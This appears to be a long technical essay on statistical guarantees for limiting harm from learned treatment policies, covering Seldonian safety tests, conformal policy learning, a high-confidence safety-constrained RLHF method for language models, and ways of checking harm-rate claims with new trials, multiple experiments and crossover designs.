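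The Seldonian algorithm had to avoid making low blood sugar worse than under the initial distribution. It never broke this limit in 200 trials, and it found improvements with one to five months of data. A similar algorithm without the safety test often returned policies that made low blood sugar worse, even though the outcomes it learned from included a penalty for low blood sugar.

Prinster and colleagues instead keep the weights small by limiting how far the new policy can move from a safe one. For each action, they take the smaller of the new policy's probability and c times the safe policy's, then rescale the results to sum to one. They raise c step by step, stopping before the weighted estimate of harm, with an allowance for one unseen case, exceeds the limit.

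In a test of this method, a small language model proposed sequences in a simulated version of molecular design. Without the control, more than 80% of its proposals soon violated the constraints, while the controlled versions kept violations near the chosen limit. The guarantee is marginal, and it allows some excess harm if changing one calibration record could greatly change c.

### A safety test for language models

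*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues, 2025) applies the Seldonian framework to language models. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a model to give responses that people prefer. Like the earlier Safe RLHF method, the paper's method learns two scores from human comparisons, one for helpfulness and one for harmfulness. The harmfulness score, called the cost, comes from pairs of responses in which people marked the more harmful one.

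Training maximises helpfulness while keeping the average cost, plus a multiple of its standard deviation, below a threshold τ. The added margin makes the model more likely to pass the test that follows. The trained model then answers held-out prompts, the cost model scores the responses, and a t-test gives an upper bound on the average cost. The method releases the model if the bound is low enough and returns no solution otherwise. As published, the algorithm compares this bound with zero instead of τ, which is equivalent when τ is zero but too lenient when τ is negative.

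Chittepu and colleagues trained three models with 1.5 to 3 billion parameters. To check the guarantee, they ran the method 30 times on the smallest, Qwen2-1.5B, with 1,000 training examples each time, τ = 0 and δ = 10%. All 30 resulting models passed the safety test, and none exceeded the limit on a large separate data set.

If the 30 trials had been independent, seeing no failures would support a failure rate below 9.5% at 95% confidence, just under the promised 10%. But the trials resampled the same data, so they were not fully independent. The test also never rejected a model, so the results would have been the same without it. The results are evidence that the cautious training works, but they do not show that the test would stop an unsafe model.

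A second experiment used Llama3.2-3B, with 72,000 examples for training and 4,000 for the safety test. Chittepu and colleagues ran each method once at each of five thresholds: 0, −4, −7, −9 and −12. The new method met all five, while Safe RLHF missed −9 and −12.

GPT-4 also compared the two methods' responses to 100 new prompts. It judged the new method's response less harmful in 46% of cases and Safe RLHF's in 29%. It judged the new method's response more helpful in 55% of cases and Safe RLHF's in 30%. The rest were ties.

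The guarantee limits the average cost, not the share of harmful responses, so very safe responses can offset harmful ones. Suppose a response is harmful when its cost is positive. One model's responses all have a cost of −1. Another model's responses have a cost of −2 in 90% of cases and +8 in the other 10%. Both models have an average cost of −1 and would pass a large enough test at τ = 0, but one in ten of the second model's responses is harmful. The harm value defined earlier does not have this problem, because it counts unharmed people as zero.

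The zero point is also uncertain. The cost model learns only from comparisons, which depend on the difference between two scores. Adding five points to every score would leave the comparisons unchanged but could move many responses from below zero to above it. Safe RLHF uses extra training terms that raise the scores of harmful responses and lower those of harmless ones, but Chittepu and colleagues leave these terms out, so their comparisons do not determine what an average cost of zero means.

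To limit the share of harmful responses, a developer could have people label each held-out response as harmful or harmless and use the exact binomial bound. With 4,000 independent prompts, finding 29 or fewer harmful responses would support a rate below 1% at 95% confidence. *SMC-ES* (2026), a method for designing control policies, similarly guarantees with confidence 1 − δ that at most a share ε of scenarios will violate a safety constraint or fall below a stated level of performance.

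Two later papers from the same group take other directions. *Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation* (Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) argues that an average can hide rare but severe harm, so it compares the new model's whole distribution of harm scores with a reference model's. Ideally, the new model's score would be no higher at any point in the ranking from safest response to worst. However, the training constraint adds up only the improvements, so a model could satisfy it by improving most responses while its worst 1% became more harmful. The constraint also has no failure probability δ.

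*Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) leaves the model unchanged. In the simplest version, the model writes several responses and the system picks the one for which helpfulness minus λ times cost is highest. The method uses a small set of prompts to choose a λ at which the average cost should meet the limit. The paper calls this a soft constraint. Like the other follow-up, the method does not bound the share of harmful responses.

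These tests cover only the kind of prompts the developer sampled. Chittepu and colleagues warn that users may rephrase harmful requests to avoid detection, and that harmful prompts may become more common after release.

### Did the policy cause the harm?

The main argument for testing measured harm is that people can observe it. In UMass Amherst's account of the insulin example, a medical researcher may not know which settings would cause low blood sugar, but can look at a day's readings and mark whether it happened. Researchers can count these events without assuming anything about the coupling, and an auditor can repeat the count, so measured harm avoids Sarvet and Stensrud's complaint that nobody can audit counterfactual harm.

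Supporters can also point out that the confidence applies to the specific policy that the decision maker releases. The decision maker fixes the candidate policy before the test and measures its harm on held-out cases. A marginal guarantee, by contrast, holds only on average over the policies that different samples would produce.

The main objection is that a policy may not have caused the bad outcomes that follow it. In the Xigris trial, 31% of the control group died within 28 days. A 5% limit on deaths would therefore rule out every available policy, including leaving patients untreated, even though sepsis caused most of the deaths. The harm rate cannot exceed the rate of bad outcomes among treated people, as in the worst-case bound, but for a disease this dangerous that limit is too high to be useful.

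The natural remedy is a relative limit, which compares the new policy with the current one, as the insulin study does. This removes the background rate of harm, which an absolute limit counts even though the policy did not cause it. But it also brings back the problem with averages, because benefits to some people can cancel harm to others. For example, a drug that kills some patients but saves more would pass a test that only requires deaths not to rise.

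The objection is weaker when the bad event would almost never happen without the policy. If a language model writes instructions for a crime, the model clearly caused that output, although the output may not harm anyone.

A safety test also covers only the harms that someone thought to measure. Thomas and colleagues explicitly exclude undesirable behaviour that the user never considered. A test of Xigris that counted only deaths would have missed the increase in serious bleeding.

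## What "with high probability" covers, and harmed out of whom

A safety test gives confidence in one policy, while conformal policy learning limits harm on average over the policies that different trials would have produced. Researchers describe both as controlling harm and use similar words for at least three other statements. In the table, H means H(π̂), the learned policy's own harm rate, which varies across data sets.

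| Form | Statement | What the probability covers | Where it appears |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marginal limit | The average of H over data sets is at most α | The data and the next person | Jin and Egami, for trials |
| High-confidence limit | H ≤ α for all but a fraction δ of data sets | The data | Thomas and colleagues, for recorded harm |
| Closeness to a target | H exceeds the target policy's harm by at most r, for all but a fraction δ of data sets | The data | Li and colleagues |
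| Large-sample limit | The average of H ends up at or below α as the number of records grows | The data and the next person | Jin and Egami, for observational records |
| Quantile over patients | At least 90% of patients have a worst-case harm rate h̄(x) no higher than some value q | Patients' covariates | Wu and colleagues |

Only the marginal and high-confidence limits keep harm below a chosen number at a given sample size.

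### From one form to another

A marginal limit of α restricts the average of H, so Markov's inequality limits how often a data set can lead to a much more harmful policy. At most half of all data sets can lead to a policy that harms a fraction 2α or more of people, and at most a tenth to one that harms 10α or more. With a limit of 5%, nearly half of all data sets could lead to policies that harm more than 10% of people, provided that the rest led to policies that harm almost nobody.

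Most of the theory concerns prediction intervals, which are ranges meant to contain a person's outcome. The error rate is the share of outcomes that fall outside their ranges. Bian and Barber (2022), in *Training-conditional coverage for distribution-free predictive inference*, describe the extreme case, in which a share α of data sets give intervals that miss every outcome and the rest give intervals that contain every outcome. Similarly, a procedure could treat everyone in the 80/20 group after a quarter of trials and nobody after the rest. Its policies would harm either 20% of people or none, but the average would be 5%, so the procedure would meet a marginal limit of 5%.

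In the other direction, suppose H is at most ε for all but a fraction δ of data sets. H cannot exceed 1 in the remaining data sets, so its average is at most ε + δ. A limit of 4% with 99% confidence therefore implies a marginal limit of 5%. A limit of 5% with 95% confidence implies only a marginal limit of about 10%, so a high-confidence limit is not automatically stronger than a marginal one. The implied marginal limit is tighter if treating everybody could harm at most a share B of people, because the average is then at most ε + δB. In the 80/20 group this gives 6% instead of 10%.

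A guarantee that the learned policy is close to a target limits harm only if we know how much harm the target does. If the target harms at most 3% of people and the learned policy adds at most 2 percentage points, the learned policy harms at most 5%, with the same confidence as the original guarantee. In the work of Li and colleagues, the target's harm rate depends on the assumed coupling.

A large-sample limit does not give a number for any particular study. Even Jin and Egami's bound on excess harm, which applies with high probability to the particular policy learned, does not give one, because it contains an unknown constant.

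### How much harm varies between calibration samples

Markov's inequality allows for procedures that nobody would use. When an analyst sets the cutoff by counting cases in separate calibration data, the variation is much smaller and follows a known distribution. For prediction intervals, *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* gives the result: with n independent calibration cases and no tied scores, the error rate follows a Beta distribution, with a mean of about α and a variance of about

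α(1 − α)/(n + 2).

With 250 cases and α = 0.1, the standard deviation of the error rate across calibration samples is √(0.09/252), or about 0.02. Roughly two thirds of samples would therefore give an error rate between 8% and 12%.

The same Beta distribution applies to conformal policy learning in a balanced trial. Let k be α(n + 1) rounded down, which is 25 here. The rule treats new people who rank above the 25th flagged person in the calibration data in priority. The share of the population who would be flagged and rank above that person follows the Beta distribution. Everyone whom treatment would harm is flagged, so H cannot exceed this share. H equals the share if the models are right and the coupling is the worst possible.

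The table assumes this worst case, and also that the policy uses its whole allowance.

| Calibration cases | Standard deviation of H | Chance that H exceeds 12% | Marginal limit that gives 95% confidence of H ≤ 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 5.2 points | 28% | 3.2% |
| 250 | 1.9 points | 14% | 6.8% |
| 1,000 | 0.9 points | 2% | 8.5% |
| 2,500 | 0.6 points | 0.1% | 9.0% |

The first three columns are for a marginal limit of 10%. Ramos, Graziadei and Cabezas (2026), in *Conformal Prediction via Transported Beta Laws*, work out how the error rate varies for prediction intervals calibrated on 30 cases. It averages below 10%, but the probability that it exceeds 15% is about 0.15, and the probability that it exceeds 20% is about 0.04. *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (2021) suggests using about 1,000 calibration cases, which typically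 keeps the error rate between 8% and 12%.

The last column shows how to turn a marginal limit into a high-confidence one by running the same method with a stricter limit. With 250 cases, an analyst who wants 95% confidence that the policy harms at most 10% of people should set the limit at 6.8%. A bound that Bian and Barber quote from Vovk (2012), based on Hoeffding's inequality, would require 2.3%, and Markov's inequality alone would require 0.5%.

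The conversion depends on keeping the calibration data separate. Splitting a small trial leaves less data for each step, so an analyst may want to use every record for both fitting and calibration. Full conformal prediction does this for prediction intervals and keeps the marginal guarantee. But Bian and Barber prove that, with some learning algorithms, a fraction of nearly α of large data sets will give intervals that almost always miss. They constructed these algorithms for the proof, and ordinary ones may do much better. In their experiments, though, the error rate could still vary widely when the fitted model was sensitive to small changes in the data. CV+, which holds out each part of the data in turn, does have a high-confidence bound on the error rate, but the bound is about 2α rather than α.

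Applying the policy to more people does not remove the variation. If a hospital calibrates a policy on 250 cases with a limit of 10%, then applies it to 10,000 people, it should expect up to 1,000 harms. Chance differences between the patients contribute a standard deviation of about 30, but the calibration sample contributes about 190, because any error in the cutoff affects all 10,000 people.

### A quantile over patients is not a confidence level

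Wu and colleagues propose a "conservative strategy" as a milder alternative to limiting worst-case harm. The analyst finds a high quantile of h̄(X), such as the value that 90% of patients do not exceed, and lowers every larger value to it. The analyst then chooses the policy with the highest average outcome, subject to a limit on this capped harm. Wu and colleagues conclude that the true harm rate is below the limit with probability at least 90%.

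That conclusion does not follow. The harm rate of a given policy is a single number, an average over all patients, so it does not vary with which patient the hospital happens to see. The average can also come mainly from the 10% of patients whose worst-case harm the cap has lowered. Here is a counterexample:

| Group | Share of people | Good outcome without treatment, μ0 | Good outcome with treatment, μ1 | Worst-case harm | Worst-case harm after the cap |
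|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| At risk | 9% | 40% | 60% | 40% | 0% |
| Everyone else | 91% | 0% | 50% | 0% | 0% |

Since 91% of people have a worst-case harm rate of zero, the 90% quantile is zero, and the cap lowers everyone's rate to zero in the constraint. Any policy then satisfies the constraint, however strict the limit. Treatment has a positive average effect in both groups, so the strategy treats everybody, and the actual harm rate can reach 0.09 × 0.4 = 3.6%, even if the limit is 2%, one of the two values Wu and colleagues use. More data would not help, because the example already assumes the analyst knows μ0 and μ1 exactly.

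Without the cap, a policy that limits worst-case harm to 2% would treat five ninths of the group at risk and everyone outside it. The conservative strategy produces 8 more good outcomes per 1,000 people than this policy and can harm 16 more. A decision maker might accept that exchange, but should not assume that the limit still holds with 90% probability.

A 2% limit with a 90% quantile guarantees only that the harm rate is below 7%. The cap affects at most 10% of people, and the policy treats only people with a positive average effect, for whom h̄(x) is below one half. The harm that the cap leaves out is therefore less than 5% of the population, which is added to the 2% limit.

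The problem does not show up in the simulations by Wu and colleagues because few of the simulated people stand out from the rest. In the version without a hidden health factor, the highest worst-case harm rate is 46% and the 90% quantile is 43%, so the cap changes very little. These two figures differ more when harm is concentrated in a small group, such as people whose records show a rare allergy.

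A similar ambiguity affects their use of expert knowledge. They say that if the assumed minimum correlation between a person's two outcomes holds "with high probability", then so do their conclusions. This is right if the phrase means confidence that the expert's minimum is correct for all patients, but not if it means that the minimum is correct for most patients, since the others could again account for most of the harm.

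### Harmed out of whom

The harm rate is a share of everyone, including people whom the policy leaves untreated. The share of treated people who suffer harm is the harm rate divided by the share treated. If a policy treats 10% of people, it can harm half of them and still meet a limit of 5% of everyone.

If a policy treats only groups in which treatment has a positive average effect, the worst-case harm rate in each treated group is below one half. If it also treats a tenth of the population or less, it harms less than 5% of the population, so a 5% limit on harm across the whole population does not restrict it. The limit can therefore look stricter than it is for a drug that few people will take.

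In Jin and Egami's simulation with a 1% limit, for example, the few people treated in the large-effect group each have about a one in three chance of harm. In the conspiracy study, the choice of denominator hardly matters because the policy treats about nine people in ten, so an estimated worst-case harm rate of 2.5% of everyone becomes 2.7% of those treated.

The choice can also change which policy is best. In the earlier example of three equal groups, the worst-case harm rates are 20% in A, 5% in B and 30% in C. If at most 5% of everyone may be harmed, the decision maker can treat all of B and half of A, which raises the average outcome by 0.133. In the worst case, this policy harms 10% of the people treated. If at most 5% of the treated may be harmed, the decision maker can treat only group B, and the gain falls to 0.067.

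Limiting harm among the treated is always at least as strict as limiting it among everyone, because a policy that harms at most 5% of those it treats cannot harm more than 5% of everyone. But a hospital could meet the limit by treating more people unnecessarily. Adding people who have almost no risk and almost nothing to gain lowers the rate, which allows the policy to treat others at high risk. Reporting the number treated, the number harmed and the average gain together would reveal this.

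### Subgroups and individuals

An overall limit of 5% would also allow a policy to harm half of a subgroup that makes up 10% of people, and nobody else. Barber, Candès and colleagues (2019), in *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference*, give a parallel example for predictions. A doctor tells each patient how far a drug is likely to lower their blood pressure, and 95% of these predictions are correct. The predictions could still be wrong for every patient under 25 if they are right often enough for older patients.

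A stricter overall limit gives subgroups some protection. If a policy harms at most 0.5% of everyone, it cannot harm more than 5% of any subgroup that contains at least a tenth of the population, because 0.5% divided by 10% is 5%. In general, an overall limit of αs ensures a limit of α in every subgroup with a share of at least s. Nobody has to name the subgroups in advance, but the stricter limit greatly reduces the policy's benefit. In the three-group example, a limit of 0.5% would allow the policy to treat only 30% of group B, for a gain of 0.02.

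Barber and colleagues prove that, without assumptions about the population, no method can protect every large subgroup with prediction intervals much narrower than those obtained by lowering the overall error rate. Any method that keeps the error rate at 5% in every subgroup with a tenth of the population needs intervals about as wide, on average, as those of a method with an overall error rate of 0.5%.

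Guarantees for each individual are harder still. Ideally, the chance of harm would be at most 5% for people with any given covariates x, without any assumption about how outcomes depend on x. Barber and colleagues cite proofs by Vovk (2012) and by Lei and Wasserman (2014) that the equivalent guarantee for prediction intervals requires intervals of infinite average length whenever covariates vary continuously.

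The same reasoning applies to treatment. With continuous covariates such as exact age and blood pressure, the data almost never include anyone identical to the next patient. An imaginary population could match the real one except in a tiny region around that patient's covariates, where treatment harms everybody. A trial of ordinary size would probably include nobody from that region, so it would produce the same data and the same policy in both populations. To be safe in the imaginary population, the method must treat people in the region at most 5% of the time. Because the method can't distinguish the two populations, the same limit applies in the real one. This argument works for every patient, so the method can do no better than treating a random 5% of people.

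Estimating h̄(x) for each patient has the same problem, since h̄(x) depends on two conditional means. *Conditional predictive inference with L^k-coverage control* (2025) lists several proofs of similar limits for inference on conditional means and medians. Avoiding these limits requires assuming that similar patients have similar outcomes. Under such smoothness assumptions, estimates of h̄(x) can become accurate as the data grow, but the guarantee then depends on the assumption.

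Subgroups chosen in advance are a workable compromise. For instance, an analyst can divide patients by age and sex and calibrate separately in each subgroup, as Jin and Egami suggest. In the three-group example, a separate worst-case limit of 5% in each group would allow treatment for all of B, a quarter of A and a sixth of C, for a gain of 0.111. A single overall limit would raise the gain to 0.133, but it allows up to 10% of group A to be harmed and leaves group C untreated.

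This takes a lot of data when subgroups are small. Dividing 250 calibration cases equally among ten subgroups leaves 25 in each, too few for the method to treat anybody at a limit of 2.5%.

Barber and colleagues also consider overlapping groups, such as all patients whose covariates are within some distance of a given patient's. Their method uses the most cautious interval from any sufficiently large group that contains the patient. The intervals remain useful if the collection of groups is simple relative to the amount of data. When groups are defined by distance, the collection becomes more complex as the number of covariates grows, so groups based on a few well-chosen covariates are easier to protect than groups based on a whole medical record.

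### Harm over many decisions

When a policy acts repeatedly, a limit on the share of people it harms at each step only loosely limits the share it harms overall. If it harms 5% of people at each of 20 steps, the overall share could be anywhere from 5%, if the same people are harmed every time, to 100%, if different people are harmed each time.

| Who suffers harm at each step | Share harmed at least once |
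|---|---|
| The same 5% of people every time | 5% |
| People chosen independently at each step | 64% |
| A different 5% every time | 100% |

The middle figure is 1 − 0.95^20. To be sure that no more than 5% of people are ever harmed, whatever the overlap, the decision maker would have to limit harm at each step to 0.25% of people.

Li and colleagues add up the harm rates of all steps, giving less weight to later ones. With a discount factor of 0.9, the total is 0.44 in all three rows, so their measure does not distinguish a policy that repeatedly harms a few people from one that harms everybody once. Which is worse depends on the harm. Twenty bad nights for one patient may be worse than one bad night for each of twenty patients, but spreading deaths over more people does not make them less bad, since each person can die only once.

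The definition also compares only the immediate outcomes of two actions in the same state. Suppose a standard painkiller gives a patient 5 points a day. A stronger one gives 6 points today but causes dependence, so either drug gives only 2 points tomorrow. The stronger drug leaves the patient with 8 points over two days instead of 10, yet the recorded harm is zero on both days. The stronger drug does better today, and tomorrow's comparison starts from the state of dependence, in which the two drugs do equally well.

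The reverse error occurs with an operation that causes pain this week but prevents years of illness. The patient counts as harmed, although the whole course of treatment leaves them better off. The Q-function in Li and colleagues' method accounts for later outcomes, but only on average, so some patients' gains can still hide other patients' later losses.

A decision maker who cares about the whole course of treatment could define harm by its result. For example, a patient might count as harmed if they would be dead after five years under the new policy but alive under the current one. Patients could then be randomised between the two policies in a trial, with each policy counted as a single treatment. The usual bound applies, so the harm rate is at most the smaller of the five-year survival rate under the current policy and the five-year death rate under the new one. The decision maker could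 also apply conformal policy learning to the trial data to decide who should start on the new policy. But the trial takes five years and does not show which of the many decisions caused the harm.

### Matching the limit to the decision

A regulator who oversees many hospitals, each learning its own policy from its own trial, can reasonably accept a marginal limit. Some hospitals will have unlucky calibration samples, but their average harm rate will roughly meet the guarantee. A single hospital that learns one policy and uses it for years can't rely on that average, so a high-confidence limit suits it better.

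The difference between calibrating a policy and testing it is smaller than it first looks. Supporters of calibration can point to the stricter cutoffs above, which give high confidence but reduce the harm allowance by about a third with 250 cases and a tenth with 2,500. Thomas and colleagues could reply that a safety test works for any fixed policy, including one that doctors have edited by hand, whereas conformal policy learning covers only the cutoff it sets. The larger disagreement is still whether to count possible counterfactual harm or recorded events.

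A guarantee of closeness to a target suits a decision maker who has already examined and accepted the target's harm, perhaps because patients and doctors agreed on how much benefit justifies a given harm. Someone who assumes a coupling may prefer this guarantee because a fixed worst-case limit can deny treatment to many people who would probably benefit. Those who plan for the worst case would object that the accepted harm rate is only as reliable as the assumed coupling.

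None of these forms gives the chance that a treatment will harm a particular patient. The closest available figure is the range of harm rates for treated people with similar covariates, together with the assumptions behind it. That range may be much higher than the limit the hospital announces for its whole population.

In these examples, the same policy can pass or fail a harm limit depending on whether the hospital divides by everyone or only by the treated, and on whether it counts harm per decision or per lifetime. People who judge policies by averages could therefore argue against harm limits altogether, because an average outcome per person has the same denominator for every policy. The objection is fair, but it also applies to limits on recorded harm, since a hospital that caps serious bleeding has to decide whether to count bleeds per patient, per treated patient or per year.

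## Checking a harm-rate claim on new data

Suppose a hospital announces that its policy harms at most 5% of patients, and an outsider wants to test the claim. A new trial, however large, shows only one outcome per person, so nobody can count the people harmed. But the outsider can estimate the lowest and highest harm rates that fit the new data. The claim is true if the highest rate is below 5% and false if the lowest is above 5%. If 5% lies between them, more data of the same kind will not settle the question.

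### An upper bound from a fresh trial

The hospital fixes its policy π before the new trial starts. Before seeing any new outcomes, the analyst also writes down a rule s that picks one trial arm for each set of covariates, with s(x) = 1 for the treated arm and 0 for the untreated arm. The analyst then looks only at people whom the policy would treat and whom chance put in the picked arm. As in conformal policy learning, a flag marks treated people with a bad outcome and untreated people with a good one. Each person contributes

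W = π(X) · 1{A = s(X)} · F / P(A = s(X) | X),

where F is 1 for a flagged person and 0 otherwise. Dividing by the probability of landing in the picked arm makes up for similar people who landed in the other one. The average of W is therefore

E[W] = E[π(X) · (s(X)(1 − μ1(X)) + (1 − s(X))μ0(X))].

Since h(x) cannot exceed 1 − μ1(x) or μ0(x), E[W] is at least H(π) for any rule and any coupling. The best rule picks the untreated arm where μ0(x) + μ1(x) is below one and the treated arm elsewhere, which makes E[W] equal to the policy's worst-case harm rate. A bad rule makes the bound higher than necessary.

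Suppose a policy with a claimed harm limit of 10% treats groups A and B from the earlier three-group example. A new trial enrols 1,000 people from each group and assigns them by coin toss.

| Group | Picked arm | People in that arm | Flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | untreated | 500 | 100 |
| B | treated | 500 | 25 |
| C | none, because the policy does not treat this group | – | 0 |

Each of the 125 flags counts double, so the estimate is 250 out of 3,000, or 8.3%. The analyst then adds a margin for chance. With equal assignment, W is always 0 or 2, so Hoeffding's margin is twice as wide as for a yes/no event, or about 0.02 for 15,000 people at 95% confidence. The number of flags also follows a binomial distribution, which allows a tighter bound.

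| People in the trial | Upper bound on harm (Hoeffding) | Upper bound on harm (exact binomial) |
|---|---|---|
| 3,000 | 12.8% | 9.6% |
| 15,000 | 10.3% | 8.9% |

The exact bound certifies the 10% limit with 3,000 people, while Hoeffding's bound narrowly fails to certify it with 15,000. The certificate applies to this particular policy with 95% confidence, even if the method that produced the policy had only a marginal guarantee or none.

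The check also works for graded outcomes, using the threshold argument from earlier. The analyst chooses a score y in advance and flags treated people who score below y and untreated people who score above it, so the check now uses both arms. The weighted share of people flagged is again an upper bound on the harm rate. With equal assignment, each person still contributes 0 or 2, so Hoeffding's margin does not change.

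### When the data can prove a violation

A trial can disprove a harm-rate claim only if the policy treats some group in which treatment has a negative average effect, because only such groups contribute to the lower bound on harm. The analyst has to choose the group in advance.

Suppose a policy treats everyone, and treatment lowers the chance of a good outcome from 70% to 50% in half of the population, so the policy must harm at least 10% of people. To estimate this minimum from a trial with equal assignment, the analyst scores each untreated person in that half with a good outcome as +2, each treated person in that half with a good outcome as −2, and everyone else as 0, then averages the scores. Because the scores have a range of 4, the Hoeffding margin for 15,000 people is 4 percentage points. If the estimate is 10%, the analyst can conclude with 95% confidence that the policy harms at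 least 6% of people, and can reject a claimed limit of 5%.

But most policies likely to be released treat only groups with a positive average effect, and Kallus shows that the lower bound on the harm rate is zero for these. If the hospital treated the 80/20 group and claimed a harm rate of at most 5%, the claim would be false. The same claim would be true for Wu and colleagues' other group, but the two groups have the same averages, so no trial with the same covariates could show whether the claim holds.

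A new trial can narrow the bounds on the harm rate by recording something the first one did not. If a blood test could identify the people in the 80/20 group whom the drug harms, everyone it identified would do well without the drug and badly with it. Both bounds would then equal 20%, even if the policy ignored the test.

### Evaluations that reuse the assumption

Some published harm figures are not an independent test of the method that produced them. In the HIV study, Li and colleagues evaluate each policy with the same kind of harm formula they use for learning, so a wrong correlation would cause the same error in both learning and evaluation.

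New data would not remove an error caused by assuming independent outcomes. In the 80/20 group, an analyst who makes that assumption would get 4% again from a new trial with a million people. The held-out bound would be 20%, so the data do not support a claim that the harm rate is at most 5%.

Researchers who simulate both outcomes for every person can count harm exactly, but they choose how those outcomes are coupled. Li and colleagues give both of a person's outcomes the same random noise, which sets the correlation to 1. In their linear simulation, the average harm of the penalised policy varies by about 0.009 between runs with 100 people and by 0.003 with 2,000. The spread is smaller because larger samples reduce sampling error under the chosen coupling, so it doesn't show what the coupling is in real patients.

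A more informative simulation would fix each outcome's distribution and vary only the coupling. The learned policy would stay the same, and the results would show how much harm it does in the best and worst cases.

### Comparing several trials

Under one extra assumption, a set of trials can reveal the coupling. Wu and Mao (2025), in *The Promises of Multiple Experiments*, suppose that the trials differ in how many people do well without treatment but not in how people respond once that outcome is given. Let p be the chance of doing well with treatment for people who would do badly without it, and q the same chance for people who would do well without it. If p and q are the same in every trial, each trial satisfies

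μ1 = (1 − μ0)p + μ0q.

Randomisation gives μ0 and μ1, so two trials with different μ0 are enough to solve for p and q. The harm rate in each trial is then μ0(1 − q).

For example, suppose that in one trial 20% of people do well without treatment and 58% do well with it, and that in a second trial 60% do well without it and 74% with it. The only solution is p = 50% and q = 90%. Treatment therefore harms a tenth of those who would have done well without it, which is 2% of people in the first trial and 6% in the second. Taken separately, the trials would allow harm rates of up to 20% and 26%.

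A third trial makes the assumption partly testable, because all the trials should lie on one straight line when we plot μ1 against μ0. Wu and Mao give a formal test of this but note that passing it does not prove the assumption. In the example, the same figures would arise if treatment harmed nobody and, among those who would do badly without it, helped 47.5% in the first trial and 35% in the second. Further trials could lie on the same line and still fit both explanations.

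Wu and Mao apply the method to ten trials of chemotherapy for colon cancer, with 9,102 patients. They estimate that, of the patients who would have survived five years without chemotherapy, 5.4% would not survive that long with it. The 95% confidence interval runs from −4.5% to 15.4%, so the data are consistent with both no harm and substantial harm. Of the patients who would have stayed free of cancer for three years without chemotherapy, they estimate that 10.4% would have a recurrence in that time with it, with an interval from 0.8% to 20.0%. Wu and Mao take this as evidence that chemotherapy harms some patients. It could also mean that response differed between the trials for other reasons, and they list several that would break their assumption, including differences in adherence and supportive care.

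Shahn and Madigan (2025), in *Identification and Estimation of Joint Potential Outcome Distributions from a Single Study*, apply the same equations within one trial, using groups such as age bands in place of separate trials. They also argue that the assumption will rarely hold exactly. Suppose people can do well without treatment either because they are young or because they carry a protective gene. Among people who do well without treatment, older people are then more likely to carry the gene. If the gene also affects how people respond to treatment, age predicts the response even among people with the same untreated outcome. Trials whose patients differ in age would have the same problem.

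Their own application shows how the method can fail. In a large field experiment on whether mailed appeals raise voter turnout, they tried grouping people by sex, age and past voting. Every grouping gave a value of q above 100%, which is impossible. After adjusting for other covariates, they estimated q at 100%, meaning that the mailings deterred nobody who would otherwise have voted. But the adjusted model cannot produce a value above 100%, so the same failure may have occurred without being visible. The estimate of 100% also made their usual confidence intervals invalid.

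Shahn and Madigan recommend letting q and p differ between groups by set amounts and solving again. A small difference can change the answer a great deal. In the two-trial example, if q were five percentage points lower in the second trial than in the first, the share of would-be successes harmed in the first trial would fall from 10% to 4%.

Ruling out some of the four types of person can also determine the coupling. *A General Framework for Identifying the Joint Potential Outcome Distribution* (2026) gives a necessary and sufficient condition for when it does. With one treatment and yes/no outcomes, ruling out any one type is enough. For instance, if nobody would have a bad outcome both with and without treatment, then everyone with a bad outcome under treatment was harmed by it, and the harm rate is 1 − μ1. Doctors would need to know from biology that a type is absent, since a trial cannot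 show this.

### Trying both options on the same person

Another approach is a crossover trial, which gives each person both options at different times, in random order. *Principled analysis of crossover designs* (Jiang and Ding, 2025) cites a review which found that 166 of 519 randomised experiments published in December 2000 used this design. It suits chronic conditions such as pain or high blood pressure, but it doesn't work when the outcome is death or a permanent cure.

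A crossover trial observes each patient with and without treatment, but at different times. Suppose a painkiller does nothing, and each patient has a good day half of the time at random. If we compare one day on the drug with one day off it, a quarter of patients will have a bad day on the drug and a good day off it, so they will appear to have been harmed. To interpret the two results as potential outcomes, an analyst has to assume that the patient's untreated outcome would have been the same on both days. Jiang and Ding's weaker assumptions allow a patient's condition to drift over time as long as the effect of treatment stays the same. That is enough to estimate average effects but not to count the people harmed.

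Repeating the comparison many times on one patient reduces this problem. *Causal inference for N-of-1 trials* (Piccininni, Stensrud and colleagues, 2024) shows that such single-patient trials estimate the average effect for that patient. With yes/no outcomes, such a trial works like an extremely detailed covariate. If a patient has a good day 95% of the time without a drug and 98% of the time with it, the drug can harm them on at most 2% of days. If both figures are 50%, the limit is 50%, and further repetition will not lower it.

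The other difficulty is carry-over, where an earlier treatment affects later outcomes. If a drug's benefits last into the untreated period, that period looks better than it should, and some patients will wrongly appear to do worse on the drug. If its side effects last, the untreated period looks worse than it should, which can hide harm. The usual remedy is a washout period without treatment. Jiang and Ding warn that this may fail when effects build up, appear late or change behaviour.

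*Individual-centric N-of-1 trials* (Piccininni, Wiehn and Konigorski, 2026) gives the example of a man in Berlin who recorded his mood and drinking every eight hours for about three months, including a month without alcohol. Drinking had no clear effect on his mood in the same eight hours but lowered it in the next eight. A comparison within each period would have missed this delayed effect. To estimate the effect, the researchers had to model his drinking, social life and mood, and assume that the relationships between them stayed the same throughout. Overall, they estimated that abstaining raised his mood by 0.05 points on a scale from −2 to 2, with a confidence interval that included zero.

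Researchers can test for carry-over if some people never receive the treatment. *Carry-over effects in GAG therapy efficacy trial solution for bladder pain syndrome* compares pain on placebo between patients who had the active treatment first and patients who could not have been affected by any earlier treatment. But carry-over is hard to model for a single patient who switches treatments only a few times, according to *Digital N‐of‐1 trials and their application in experimental physiology*.

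### Records from everyday use

Once a hospital follows its policy, almost everyone in a group the policy treats gets the treatment. The hospital can still count bad outcomes among them, and their rate is an upper bound on the harm rate. But it no longer learns how the group would do without treatment, so it cannot tighten that bound or compute a lower bound. Continuing to randomise a small share of patients would fix this, but some of them would miss a treatment that probably helps them.

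Without randomisation, unmeasured confounding can make the bound too low. Sensitivity analyses of the two means that determine the bound can show how much confounding there could be before the claim no longer holds.

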